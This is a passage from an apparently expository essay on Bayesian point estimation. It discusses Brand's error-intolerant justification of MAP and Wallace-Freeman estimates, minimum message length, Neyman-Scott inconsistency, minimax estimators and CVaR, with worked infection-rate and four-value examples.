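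Brand rules this out as follows. Let $v_0$ be the highest posterior probability and $v_1$ the next highest. Because the probabilities sum to 1, all but finitely many values have a combined probability of less than $v_0 - v_1$. The remaining values are at least some fixed distance apart, so at a low enough tolerance no answer is close enough to two of them. An answer that is not close to a most probable value then gets at most $v_1$ from one of these values and less than $v_0 - v_1$ from all the rest, for a total of less than $v_0$. The best answers must therefore stay close to a most probable value, and they converge to it as the tolerance shrinks.

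The 2024 version avoids all this and also lets the shape of the risk attitude change as the tolerance falls. For hypotheses with positive probability, the definitions give the same estimate.

### Restricting the mean to possible values

A defender of squared loss can object that the electron example is unfair because a statistician need not consider 1.1. Under Brand's own definition, a Bayes estimator can take only possible values of the unknown, and 1.1 becomes the answer only after Brand extends the definition to all numbers. If the only candidates are 1 and 2, their expected squared losses are 0.1 and 0.9, so the physicist answers 1, as an error-intolerant person would.

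The restriction does not remove the disagreement in general. In the four-value example, the expected squared losses of the possible values are 16.05 for 0, 12.75 for 1, 11.45 for 2 and 73.05 for 10. The value 2 has the lowest loss, but its probability is only 0.20, half that of the MAP estimate.

Disagreements of this kind can arise in ordinary research. Choirat and Seri (2012), in *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models*, describe a problem about tumour transplants in mice, where the unknown is the number of genes that determine whether a transplant takes. For one type of mating, the probability that it takes is $(3/4)^\theta$ if there are $\theta$ genes. Suppose that 4 out of 10 transplants take, and that every number of genes from 1 to 6 was equally probable beforehand. The posterior probabilities are then:

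| Number of genes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The mean is 3.6, so the whole number with the smallest expected squared loss is 4. The MAP estimate is 3.

Brand responds to the objection by arguing that impossible values are only the most obvious sign of a broader problem. Suppose the physicist allows a tiny probability that charge can take any value between one and two electrons. Then 1.1 is possible but extremely improbable, and squared loss still leads to it or a value very close to it. Squared loss can select an answer because it is a compromise between other values, whatever its own probability.

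The same is true of the answer 2 in the four-value example. It beats 1 only because there is a 0.15 probability that the truth is 10. If new evidence ruled out 10 and left the relative probabilities of the other values unchanged, the mean would drop to 0.76 and the best possible value under squared loss would be 1. Under zero-one loss, whether 0 is better than 1 depends only on which is more probable.

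If larger errors are worse, though, the possibility of 10 is a good reason to prefer an estimate of 2 to an estimate of 1. Brand's reply explains why the two estimates differ but gives no independent reason to prefer the MAP estimate.

### How small the tolerance has to be

Error-intolerant estimation describes what happens as the tolerance vanishes, but real tolerances are positive. The possible values in the four-value example are at least 1 apart, and with a sharp cutoff the best answer changes several times as the cutoff rises:

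| Largest acceptable error | A best answer | Chance that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 or more, but below 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 or more, but below 5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 5 or more | 5 | 1 |

A person who accepts errors of up to 1 raises the chance of an acceptable result from 0.65 to 0.85 by answering 1 instead of 0, the most probable value. A person who accepts errors of up to 5 can avoid any risk by answering 5, which is always close enough. If the answer must be one of the possible values, 0 remains the best choice up to a cutoff of 1, because each possible value is then close enough only to itself.

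So the tolerance must be small compared with the gaps between plausible values. In the electron example, the gap is a whole electron, so the condition is easy to meet. In the example with 60 clustered values, the cutoff had to be below 0.195, and it would have had to be even lower if the values had been closer together or the MAP estimate less dominant.

The best estimate depends on how much credit a person gives to near misses, as well as on their tolerance. With a sharp cutoff, every error below the tolerance is as good as no error. Under the function $T$ given earlier, an error of half the tolerance gets only a quarter of the credit of an exact answer. With $T$ and absolute loss, 0 remains the best answer in the four-value example up to a tolerance of 4.5. The MAP estimate can therefore be right for people who tolerate some error, provided that they give little credit for being close.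 Someone who gives nearly full credit up to the edge of the tolerance should check the numbers before relying on the theorem.

### Whether all errors cost the same

Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, asked which loss functions make the most probable category the best answer for every posterior. If the list of categories is finite and a wrong answer never has a smaller loss than a right one, only zero-one loss does, apart from changes that don't affect the choice, such as multiplying all the losses by the same positive number.

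Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and overlooking an illness has a loss of 3. If the probability of illness is $p$, answering "ill" has an expected loss of $1 - p$ and answering "healthy" has an expected loss of $3p$. "Ill" is therefore the better answer whenever $p$ is above one quarter, even though it is the less probable one until $p$ reaches one half.

This seems to conflict with Brand's theorem, which holds for almost any loss function. The theorem can be that general because $T$ removes the differences between errors before they can affect the choice. Once the tolerance is low enough, $T(L(\theta, a))$ is in effect zero-one loss, whatever $L$ is. If one wrong drug would kill the patient and another would do nothing, $L$ can assign them different losses, but an error-intolerant person is by definition indifferent to the difference. The theorem's generality is therefore less reassuring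 than it looks, since it comes from using almost none of the information in the loss function.

High stakes do not make all errors equally bad. Brand describes error intolerance as a "bet the ranch" situation, which fits a gambler who has staked everything on one horse, because he loses the ranch whichever other horse wins. A doctor choosing between drugs is usually in a different position, because two mistakes can both be terrible and one of them still much worse. Gneiting cites a textbook by Witten and colleagues (2011), who doubted that one could easily find any application in which different kinds of error were equally bad. That probably goes too far, since a wrong password or lock combination is useless however close it is. But anyone who assumes that all errors are equally bad needs to justify the assumption in each case.

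### When the most probable hypothesis is improbable

The most probable coin in the drawer had a probability below one half, and with many hypotheses the MAP estimate can be almost certain to be wrong. Choirat and Seri mention an early attempt to estimate the molecular weight of insulin on the assumption that it was a whole number. If the posterior in such a problem covered 200 neighbouring whole numbers, with a probability of 0.010 for the most probable and 0.009 for the next, the MAP estimate would be wrong 99% of the time. The theorem shows only that every other answer would be wrong even more often, and a gambler who can decline the bet should do so.

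An improbable winner also makes the assumption of equal costs much more delicate. Let $p$ be the posterior probability of the MAP estimate and $q$ that of a rival. Suppose that being wrong costs 1 after naming the MAP estimate, but on average only $1 - \delta$ after naming the rival, perhaps because the rival is closer to the other plausible values. The rival then has the smaller expected cost if $(1 - q)(1 - \delta) < 1 - p$, that is, if

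$$\delta > \frac{p - q}{1 - q}.$$

In the electron example, this is $0.8/0.9$, so errors after answering 2 would have to be 89% less bad before 2 became the better answer. The figure is 20% between 0 and 1 in the four-value example, and about 0.1% in the insulin example. A physicist can therefore safely answer 1 even if all errors are only roughly equally bad, but a chemist with the insulin posterior would need them to be equally bad to within about one part in a thousand.

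More data usually helps the chemist more than a different estimator would. Choirat and Seri show that, under mild conditions, the probability of choosing a wrong hypothesis by maximum likelihood falls exponentially with the number of independent observations, provided the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the true one. If all the hypotheses have the same prior probability, the maximum likelihood choice is also the MAP estimate.

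## Extending the rule to continuous quantities

Brand's argument for the MAP estimate does not cover continuous quantities, because every exact value has probability zero. The density mode, which looks like the natural replacement, depends on the scale used to describe the quantity. Brand's solution is the Wallace-Freeman estimate, which is the same on every scale but needs several further assumptions.

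### How the density mode moves

In the earlier example, one person out of ten tests positive and the prior for the infection rate $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The likelihood has one factor of $p$ for the positive test and nine factors of $1-p$ for the negative ones. The prior is constant, so the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood, $p(1-p)^9$.

Several curves of the form $p^a(1-p)^b$ will come up, and one formula gives the peak of each. The logarithm of the curve has slope $a/p - b/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = a/(a+b)$. The density mode is therefore $1/10 = 0.100$. For the mean, we need the area under the curve between 0 and 1, which is $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$ when $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Averaging $p$ over the posterior gives

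$$\frac{2!\,9!/12!}{1!\,9!/11!} = \frac{2}{12} = 0.167.$$

Now take the second analyst, who works with log-odds. A small step in log-odds corresponds to a step $p(1-p)$ times as large in probability, so the density per unit of log-odds is proportional to

$$p(1-p)^9 \times p(1-p) = p^2(1-p)^{10}.$$

The density on the log-odds scale peaks at an infection rate of $2/12 = 0.167$. The two analysts agree on the probability of every range of infection rates, yet one reports a mode of 0.100 and the other a mode of 0.167. On the probability scale, the density is 17% lower at 0.167 than at 0.100. But a short interval of log-odds covers 54% more of the probability scale at 0.167 than an interval of the same length does at 0.100, so the density on the log-odds scale is higher at 0.167.

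In *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds*, Jermyn (2005) explains that the analysts disagree because they are answering different questions. Each compares tiny regions of equal size and picks the one most likely to contain the true value, but regions of equal size on one scale have unequal sizes on the other. In one of Jermyn's examples, the position of a point in a plane has a density proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)}$, which is highest at the origin. In polar coordinates, the density of the point's distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $r e^{-r^2}$, which is highest at about 0.71.

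The same thing happens in ordinary statistical work. Jermyn considers $n$ measurements, with sum of squares $S$, from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown spread. With a standard prior for the spread, the density mode of the standard deviation corresponds to a variance of $S/(n+1)$, but the density mode of the variance is $S/(n+2)$. With five measurements, these are $S/6$ and $S/7$.

### What a shrinking tolerance selects

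Brand keeps the discrete-case axiom, which rules out any answer that does worse than some other answer at every sufficiently low tolerance. Its implications for a continuous quantity are easiest to see with a sharp cutoff, where the answer $a$ succeeds if its loss is below $\varepsilon$ and fails otherwise.

Close to $a$, a smooth loss is again approximately $\tfrac12 c(a)(\theta-a)^2$, where $c(a)$ is its second derivative with respect to the true value $\theta$, taken at $\theta = a$. The loss is then below $\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/c(a)}$ of $a$. The posterior probability of that interval is roughly its width times the height of the density:

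$$P(\text{success}) \approx \frac{f(a \mid x)}{\sqrt{c(a)}} \times 2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The last factor is the same for every answer, so at a low enough tolerance the best answer maximises $f(a\mid x)/\sqrt{c(a)}$. Where the loss rises steeply, fewer near misses are acceptable, so an answer needs a higher density to be chosen. Giving partial credit for near misses changes the constant but not the ranking of answers.

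With several unknowns, the second derivatives form a matrix $H(\theta)$ and the acceptable region is an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H(\theta)}$, so Brand's general estimate is the value that maximises

$$\frac{f(\theta \mid x)}{\sqrt{\det H(\theta)}}.$$

The proof requires the posterior density and loss to be smooth, the matrix $H$ to be positive definite (so that the loss rises in every direction), and a maximum to exist.

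In the discrete case, the loss function dropped out as the tolerance shrank. Here its curvature remains, and three losses that someone might reasonably use give three different infection rates:

| Loss | $\sqrt{c(p)}$ is proportional to | Quantity to maximise | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the rate | 1 | $p(1-p)^9$ | 0.100 |
| Squared error in the log-odds | $1/[p(1-p)]$ | $p^2(1-p)^{10}$ | 0.167 |
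| Squared percentage error | $1/p$ | $p^2(1-p)^9$ | 0.182 |

Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it leads to the density mode. The density mode is therefore a reasonable choice for someone whose tolerance for error is a fixed number of units, whatever the true value.

Brand shows that other losses can produce the estimate that maximises the likelihood times any chosen positive function $g(\theta)$, which statisticians call penalised maximum likelihood. For a single unknown with prior density $h$, one such loss is the squared error multiplied by $(h(a)/g(a))^2$. The square root of its curvature is proportional to $h/g$, and dividing the posterior density by this square root replaces the prior $h$ with $g$.

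So error intolerance alone rules out very little. Brand takes this as evidence that the axiom is not too strong, and adds that it still rules out estimators that trade errors off against each other, such as the posterior mean. The infection example counts against that second claim. With a uniform prior and $k$ positive tests out of $n$, the posterior mean is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, and the density mode on the log-odds scale corresponds to the same value. An error-intolerant person who judges errors by log-odds would therefore report the posterior mean for any data.

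### Four axioms on the loss function

To narrow the choice, Brand proposes four conditions for a reasonable loss function:

- **Invariance to representation of parameters.** The loss is the same whichever scale describes the unknown quantity. Squared error fails this condition.
- **Invariance to representation of observations.** The loss does not depend on how someone records the data, for example in polar or Cartesian coordinates.
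- **Invariance to irrelevant alternatives.** The loss from naming one value when another is true depends only on those two values and on what the model and prior imply about them. Brand's illustration concerns the estimate. If the best place in Australia to dig for gold is Melbourne, it is still the best place when the question covers only the mainland.
- **Invariance to superfluous information.** Adding data that carry no information about the unknown, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss, does not change the loss.

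The argument for the parameter condition uses the example of a cube. Someone who thinks that its sides are most likely 2 metres long should estimate its volume as 8 cubic metres. The posterior mean can break this rule, because it depends on whether lengths or volumes are averaged. Dowe (2008), in *Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference*, imagines a statistician who gives three estimates that no cube could satisfy together: 0.98 for the side, 1.03 for the area of a face and 0.97 for the volume.

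The example shows that a person should not give contradictory answers, but not that every scale should be treated equally. An engineer could find the density mode for the side and cube it whenever someone asks for the volume. The answers would then agree, though they would depend on the choice to start with the side. Dowe has a better argument for invariance, which is that not every problem has a natural scale to start with.

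### Why the axioms lead to Fisher information

Suppose the true value is $\theta_1$ and the estimate is $\theta_2$. For a given number of unknowns, the condition on irrelevant alternatives implies that the loss can depend only on the two values, their prior densities and the distribution of the data under each. Stretching or squeezing the parameter scale can change the values and their prior densities to almost anything without affecting the distributions of the data. If the loss must stay the same under all such changes, it can depend only on those two distributions.

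Brand's proof relabels the data so that they are uniformly distributed under $\theta_2$, cuts their range into thin slices and sorts the slices by likelihood ratio, $r(x) = f(x\mid\theta_1)/f(x\mid\theta_2)$. Pairs of distributions with the same spread of likelihood ratios look identical after this sorting, so the condition on observations requires them to have the same loss. With discrete data, relabelling cannot reshape the probabilities in this way, so the proof also needs the condition on superfluous information.

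What remains is to find the curvature of the loss when $\theta_1$ is very close to $\theta_2$. For a single parameter, let $\delta$ be the gap between them. The likelihood ratio is then approximately $1 + \delta\,s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta_2$. Because probabilities add up to 1, the average of $r(x)$ under $\theta_2$ is exactly 1, and contributions to the loss that depend only on this average disappear. The leading term that survives is

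$$L(\theta_1,\theta_2) \approx \tfrac12\,\gamma\,\delta^2\, E[s(x)^2],$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The average $E[s(x)^2]$ is the Fisher information, $F(\theta)$. Different losses can have different values of $\gamma$, but for each loss it is the same at every parameter value, so it does not affect which answer is best. Brand's general estimate thus becomes the value that maximises

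$$\frac{f(\theta\mid x)}{\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}},$$

which is the Wallace-Freeman estimate. The Hellinger loss from Robert's example, in its squared form, satisfies all four axioms, and so do many others.

In the infection example, the slope of the log-likelihood with $k$ positive tests is $(k-10p)/[p(1-p)]$. The variance of $k$ is $10p(1-p)$, so the Fisher information is $10/[p(1-p)]$. Dividing the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information gives a curve proportional to $p^{1.5}(1-p)^{9.5}$, which peaks at $1.5/11 = 0.136$. On the log-odds scale, the Fisher information is $10p(1-p)$ and the posterior density is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^{10}$. The same division gives the same curve, up to a constant, so the estimate is again 0.136.

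### Origins in message length

Chris Wallace and Peter Freeman introduced the estimate in 1987, motivated more by data compression than by losses. It belongs to minimum message length inference, which Wallace and David Boulton began in 1968. The idea is to send the data in a two-part message. One part states an estimate, and the other encodes the data in the way that would be shortest if that estimate were true.

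An event with probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ binary digits to encode, so less probable events need more digits. A sender who allows many finely spaced estimates can choose one that fits the data closely, but needs more digits to specify it. In Wallace and Boulton's strict version of the method, from 1975, the sender chooses the list of permitted estimates, and the data that go with each, to minimize the expected length of the whole message.

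Wallace (1996), in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, works through the simple case of a single measurement with normally distributed noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$, where all true values over a long range are equally plausible. The permitted estimates are then evenly spaced points, a distance $s$ apart. Widening the gaps shortens the statement of the estimate by $\log s$ but lengthens the description of the data by $s^2/(24\sigma^2)$ on average. The total is shortest when $s = \sqrt{12}\,\sigma$, or about $3.46\sigma$. The strict estimate is therefore the measurement rounded to the nearest of these points. This rounding is a sensible way to save digits, but it can move the estimate as far as $1.73\sigma$ from the measurement, which makes it a peculiar way to estimate a quantity.

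The Fisher information in that example is $1/\sigma^2$, so the spacing is $\sqrt{12/F}$. Suppose this formula is roughly right in other problems. Stating $\theta$ to that precision then takes a message of length about $-\log[h(\theta)\sqrt{12/F(\theta)}]$, where $h$ is the prior density, and encoding the data adds $-\log f(x\mid\theta)$. The total length is shortest where $h(\theta)f(x\mid\theta)/\sqrt{F(\theta)}$ is greatest, which gives the Wallace-Freeman estimate.

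Wallace and Freeman needed an approximation because the strict method is rarely usable. Brand cites a 2002 proof by Graham Farr and Wallace that computing the strict estimate is NP-hard (nobody knows an efficient general algorithm) even for data with only three possible outcomes. Wallace and Freeman had no guarantee of how close their approximation would be to the strict estimate. By 2005, Joshua Comley and David Dowe were recommending the MAP estimate for discrete problems and the Wallace-Freeman estimate for continuous ones. In message-length theory, both approximate the strict estimate, whereas Brand derives each directly.

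The older theory was closer to Brand's aims than this suggests. Wallace and Boulton started from the MAP estimate and wanted to extend it in a way that did not depend on the scale. According to a story Brand quotes, Wallace approached the problem as a Bayesian and Boulton as someone interested in coding, and they worked separately for about six weeks before finding that they had arrived at the same mathematics.

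### Other estimates that do not depend on the scale

Jermyn derived the Wallace-Freeman estimate without approximation in 2005, so Brand's claim that the axioms give the first theoretical justification not relying on approximations is too strong. Jermyn starts from the principle that whatever distinguishes one parameter value from another should come either from the prior or from the distributions of the data. The distance between parameter values should therefore come from the distance between those distributions, and the usual choice of distance leads to the Fisher information. The corresponding volume is $\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}$ per unit of the original scale. The posterior density per unit of this volume is $f(\theta\mid x)/\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}$, and its peak is the Wallace-Freeman estimate. Brand adds the connection to error tolerance.

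Later work uses similar corrections. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) also uses geometry to define a mode that does not change with the scale. *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* (2023), which is about approximating whole posteriors, divides the density by the same kind of determinant and calls the resulting mode the Hausdorff MAP. It reports that approximations built around either this point or the ordinary density mode can be good, so removing the dependence on scale is not always necessary in practice.

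Jermyn's distance also gives an invariant version of the posterior mean, the value with the smallest expected squared distance from the truth. The distance between two infection rates is proportional to the difference between their values of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The posterior average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is 0.403, and squaring the sine of that average gives an estimated rate of 0.153. Bernardo's intrinsic loss gave about the same figure. The median, 0.148, does not depend on the scale either, at least for a single unknown.

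Invariance therefore does not favour the Wallace-Freeman estimate over these alternatives. The reason to prefer 0.136 to 0.153 has to come from error intolerance.

### Whether the scale should matter

Brand wrote in 2018 that the axioms apply equally wherever people use loss functions. The 2024 paper still defends the conditions on observations and superfluous information for estimation in general, but now limits the conditions on parameters and irrelevant alternatives to error-intolerant estimation.

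Brand gives good reasons for the retreat. The scale represents how serious the errors are, which depends on the problem. The difference between 0.001% and 0.0001% may matter more than the difference between 4% and 5% for the probability that a dangerous experiment has crossed its safety limits, but it would not for the probability that a customer answers an advertisement.

Brand holds that these considerations disappear when only being correct matters, not being close. That is convincing for a list of hypotheses, where someone can be exactly right. With a continuous quantity, success can only mean being close, and closeness needs a scale. Shrinking the tolerance to zero does not remove the need for a scale, because the curvature of the loss still determines the relative widths of the acceptable intervals around different answers.

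In practice, tolerances usually have units. If a health agency can use any estimate within one percentage point of the true infection rate, its best estimate is almost exactly the density mode, 0.100, which has an 8.5% probability of being close enough. If the agency needs an estimate within 10% of the true rate's value, its best estimate is about 0.18. The Wallace-Freeman estimate is not the best for either tolerance, so it is mainly useful when nobody can say which scale the tolerance is on.

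The choice of estimate often matters little, however. With a tolerance of one percentage point, answering 0.136 lowers the chance of success only from 8.5% to 8.0%, and answering 0.167 lowers it to 7.1%. More data brings the estimates closer together. With 100 positive tests out of 1,000, the density mode is 0.1000 on the probability scale and 0.1008 on the log-odds scale, and the Wallace-Freeman estimate is 0.1004. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.0095, more than ten times the largest difference between these estimates.

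### Placing the axioms on the estimator instead

Brand's four axioms apply to the loss function. If they applied to the estimator, they would not single out the Wallace-Freeman estimate, because the maximum likelihood estimate also stays the same when someone changes the parameter scale, records the data differently, removes other candidate values or adds irrelevant data. The maximum likelihood estimate ignores the prior, so it is an odd estimate for Bayesian axioms to permit.

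Brand proves that maximum likelihood has all four properties by constructing two loss functions that both lead to it as the tolerance shrinks. Neither loss has all four, but each property holds for at least one of them. For a single unknown, the first loss is the squared error multiplied by the square of the prior density at the answer. It satisfies every axiom except invariance to the parameter scale. The second is the squared Hellinger loss with a multiplier that contains the prior density and the Fisher information. It is invariant to the scale, but it fails the condition on irrelevant alternatives because it depends on how the distribution of the data changes at neighbouring parameter values.

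Brand excludes it by relying on the loss principle (the 2024 paper's term), under which a reasonable estimator must come from a reasonable loss function. Brand regards this as almost part of the definition of Bayesian estimation, in which one starts with a loss and derives the estimate from it. Bernardo and Robert, who both start with losses, would probably agree.

But a Bayesian who starts from a loss normally asks how bad each error would be, and the four axioms hardly concern that. Their appeal comes mostly from examples about answers, such as the cube and the search for gold, and maximum likelihood handles those examples just as well. Someone who accepts the axioms because of the examples still needs a separate reason to apply them to losses. Brand acknowledges this gap and calls a set of axioms that refers directly to estimators perhaps the most intriguing open question.

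### Dependence on the sampling plan

The Fisher information is an average over all the data an experiment might have produced, so it depends on the plan for collecting them. Suppose the testers had planned to stop at the first positive result, instead of after ten tests, and it came on the tenth test. The likelihood is still proportional to $p(1-p)^9$, so with the same uniform prior, the posterior and its mean, median and density mode are unchanged.

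The Wallace-Freeman estimate is different. Each test contributes Fisher information of $1/[p(1-p)]$. The original plan always has ten tests, whereas the new one has $1/p$ tests on average, so its total information is $1/[p^2(1-p)]$. Dividing the posterior density by the square root of this gives

$$p(1-p)^9 \times p\sqrt{1-p} = p^2(1-p)^{9.5},$$

which peaks at $2/11.5 = 0.174$. Two teams with the same prior and the same ten results would report 0.136 and 0.174 because they had different intentions about when to stop.

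Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, according to which data with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. The Wallace-Freeman estimate violates it. The new plan does distinguish low infection rates more finely, since it leads to longer runs of tests when the rate is low, and a defender could cite this to justify the violation. But it is hard to see why this should affect how much harm a mistake does, since the harm to a patient when an agency misjudges the infection rate doesn't depend on what the testers intended.

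One could avoid the problem by basing the loss on the distribution of a single test, which would give 0.136 under both plans. But this would violate Brand's axioms, which require the loss to depend only on the distributions of the data that the experiment produces.

Dowe, who favours message-length methods, raises a related objection to the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}$. He finds it odd that prior beliefs should depend on the data. The Wallace-Freeman estimate doesn't change the prior, but it later divides by $\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}$, which brings back a similar dependence. With the Jeffreys prior, the two factors cancel and the Wallace-Freeman estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate, which is 0.100 under either plan.

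### Many unknowns at once

Dividing by the Fisher information makes little difference when the number of parameters is fixed and there is plenty of data, but it can make a large and permanent difference when the number of parameters grows with the data. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published the standard example in 1948. In one version, a laboratory measures each of $N$ objects twice with the same instrument. Every object has its own unknown size, and all the measurements have the same unknown error variance, $\sigma^2$.

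Maximum likelihood estimates each size as the midpoint of its two measurements. The measurements are usually closer to their midpoint than to the true size, so their deviations from the midpoint are too small. The average squared deviation, $s^2$, is the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance, and it approaches half the true variance as the number of objects grows. Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent because it does not converge to the true value.

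Supporters of minimum message length long presented the Neyman-Scott problem as a success for their method. Dowe cites work suggesting that the method remains consistent when data per parameter is limited. Dowe also mentions a conjecture that only Bayesian methods can be both consistent and independent of the scale in such problems. Brand (2016), in *MML is not Consistent for Neyman-Scott*, showed that the success depends on the prior.

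The square root of the determinant of the Fisher information is proportional to $1/\sigma^{N+1}$, with one factor of $1/\sigma$ for each of the $N$ sizes and one for $\sigma$ itself. Supporters had used a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$. With that prior, dividing the posterior density by the Fisher term raises the estimated variance to $2s^2$, which converges to the correct value. But a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^{N+1}$ cancels the Fisher term, and the estimate is then $s^2$. Brand proved that the strict method also gives $s^2$ under that prior.

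One could blame the unusual prior. Brand replies that it is not pathological, because the same failure occurs with the $1/\sigma$ prior if the model expresses each object's size as a multiple of $\sigma$. Still, the failure is not specific to message-length methods. Integrating out the sizes shows what happens to the other estimates when the true variance is 1 and the number of objects is very large:

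| Prior | Posterior mean of the variance | Wallace-Freeman estimate | Density mode for $\sigma$ and all the sizes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sigma$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| $1/\sigma^{N+1}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

(The density mode is converted to a variance.) Under the second prior, the whole posterior for the variance concentrates around the wrong value, so the posterior mean is no better than the Wallace-Freeman estimate. Brand's result refutes the claim that message-length methods are consistent in general, but it is not a reason to prefer the posterior mean. Under the usual prior, the Wallace-Freeman estimate does much better than the density mode.

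Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, blames the model itself, arguing that it is ill-defined and that maximum likelihood is consistent once the model is recast. Recasting the model may be the best advice for anyone who has to estimate the variance. But the general claim about message length still fails, because it was supposed to hold for the original model.

For discrete problems, the MAP estimate has a much stronger guarantee. Brand and Hendrey (2019), in *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems*, proved that when the possible parameter values and observations are countable, the MAP estimate is consistent in every problem where any estimator is. The strict message-length estimate can be inconsistent even in some problems where maximum likelihood is consistent. The Wallace-Freeman estimate also lacks the MAP estimate's guarantee. Brand notes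 that under the Jeffreys prior it is inconsistent whenever maximum likelihood is.

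## The case for limiting the largest error

An engineer who underestimates a pump's failure rate by a factor of ten is likely to lose the plant, while one who underestimates it by 5% is not. When people call errors costly, they often mean large errors like the first. The MAP and Wallace-Freeman estimates give no special protection against these, because all errors beyond the tolerance count the same. Other estimators do protect against them, but usually with a worse average result or a smaller chance of being exactly right.

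### Minimax estimation

The oldest of these is the minimax estimator, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s while founding statistical decision theory. It needs no prior. For each possible true value, an estimator has an expected loss, averaged over all the data the experiment might produce. The minimax estimator is the one whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald compared the problem to a game against nature, in which nature picks the true value that is worst for the statistician.

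Suppose $n$ people take a test for an infection, $x$ of them test positive, and the loss is the squared error in the estimated infection rate. The obvious estimate is $x/n$. Its expected loss is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true rate, and this is largest when $p$ is one half. With ten people, the maximum is 0.025.

A statistician can lower this maximum by pulling the estimate towards one half, as if $b$ more people had tested positive and $b$ more had tested negative. The estimate is then $(x+b)/(n+2b)$. Its expected loss is its variance plus the square of its bias:

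$$\frac{np(1-p) + b^2(1-2p)^2}{(n+2b)^2} = \frac{b^2 + (n-4b^2)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2b)^2}.$$

With $b = \sqrt{n}/2$, the term containing $p$ disappears, so the expected loss is the same for every infection rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{x+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{expected loss} = \frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

For ten people this is 0.0144, which is 42% below the maximum for $x/n$.

No estimator has a smaller maximum expected loss than this one. It is the posterior mean under a Beta$(\sqrt n/2, \sqrt n/2)$ prior, so no estimator has a smaller average loss under that prior. Its expected loss is constant, so its average loss equals its maximum. An estimator with a lower maximum would therefore have a lower average too, which is impossible.

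If one person in ten tests positive, the minimax estimate is 0.196, compared with 0.100 for $x/n$ and 0.167 for the posterior mean under a uniform prior. The expected squared losses with ten people are:

| True infection rate | $x/n$ | Posterior mean, uniform prior | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0074 | 0.0144 |
| 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0107 | 0.0144 |
| 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0144 |

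### The price of the guarantee

Critics usually object that minimax estimation is too pessimistic. If the true infection rate is 1%, the minimax estimator has about 15 times the expected loss of $x/n$. A health agency that knows the infection is rare would lose a lot of accuracy to guard against a rate near one half.

A defender can reply that the agency should not use minimax if it knows that much, and that for someone who knows nothing, the guarantee adds little to the average loss. If all infection rates are equally plausible, the average expected loss with ten people is 0.0139 for the posterior mean and 0.0144 for the minimax estimator, only 4% more. The case for minimax weakens as data accumulate. With 1,000 people, the minimax estimator's average loss is 41% higher than the posterior mean's, and its maximum expected loss is only 6% lower.

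The prior behind the minimax estimator is also an odd description of anyone's beliefs. It is equivalent to 1.6 imaginary positive tests and 1.6 negative ones when the agency tests ten people, but to 15.8 of each when it tests 1,000. Nobody's opinion about an infection should depend on the planned sample size. However, users of minimax do not claim to hold these beliefs and regard the prior only as the one that makes the problem hardest.

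The dependence on remote possibilities is harder to defend. It is clearest when someone applies the worst-case rule to a posterior, because the rule ignores the probabilities and limits only the largest possible error. In the four-value example, including 1,000 as a fifth possible value, with a probability of one in a billion, would move the answer from 5 to 500. Remote disasters can deserve attention, but here the answer depends entirely on which values someone thought to include.

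The rule gives no answer for many posteriors. Under a normal posterior, every estimate could be wrong by any amount, so none has a smaller maximum error than another. Wald's version often avoids this problem by averaging over the data. The mean of $n$ normal measurements with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$ whatever the true value, and no estimator has a lower maximum expected squared error.

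A compromise is to minimise the average loss over a chosen percentage of cases, those with the largest losses. This criterion is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (2026) applies it to Bayesian problems. With squared loss in the four-value example, the best answer is 2.15 (the mean) when all cases count, 3 when only the worst half count, and 5 when only the worst 30% or fewer do. The best answer still depends on the probabilities. If the value 10 had a probability of one in a million, the answer for the worst 30% would drop to about 1.

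CVaR also stays finite for normal data. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) shows that, for any estimator of a normal mean, the average squared error in the worst fraction $t$ of cases is at least of the order of $(\sigma^2/n)\log(1/t)$, unless the range of possible means caps the error first. The logarithm only doubles between the worst 1% of cases and the worst 0.01%.

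### Losses that rise exponentially

Someone who trusts the posterior can keep the ordinary method of minimising expected loss and choose a loss that rises very steeply. Under the exponential loss $\exp(|\theta - a|)$, each extra unit of error multiplies the loss by about 2.7. In the four-value example, increasing an answer $a$ between 2 and 10 adds expected loss at the rate

$$e^{a}\,(0.40 + 0.25e^{-1} + 0.20e^{-2}) = 0.519\,e^{a},$$

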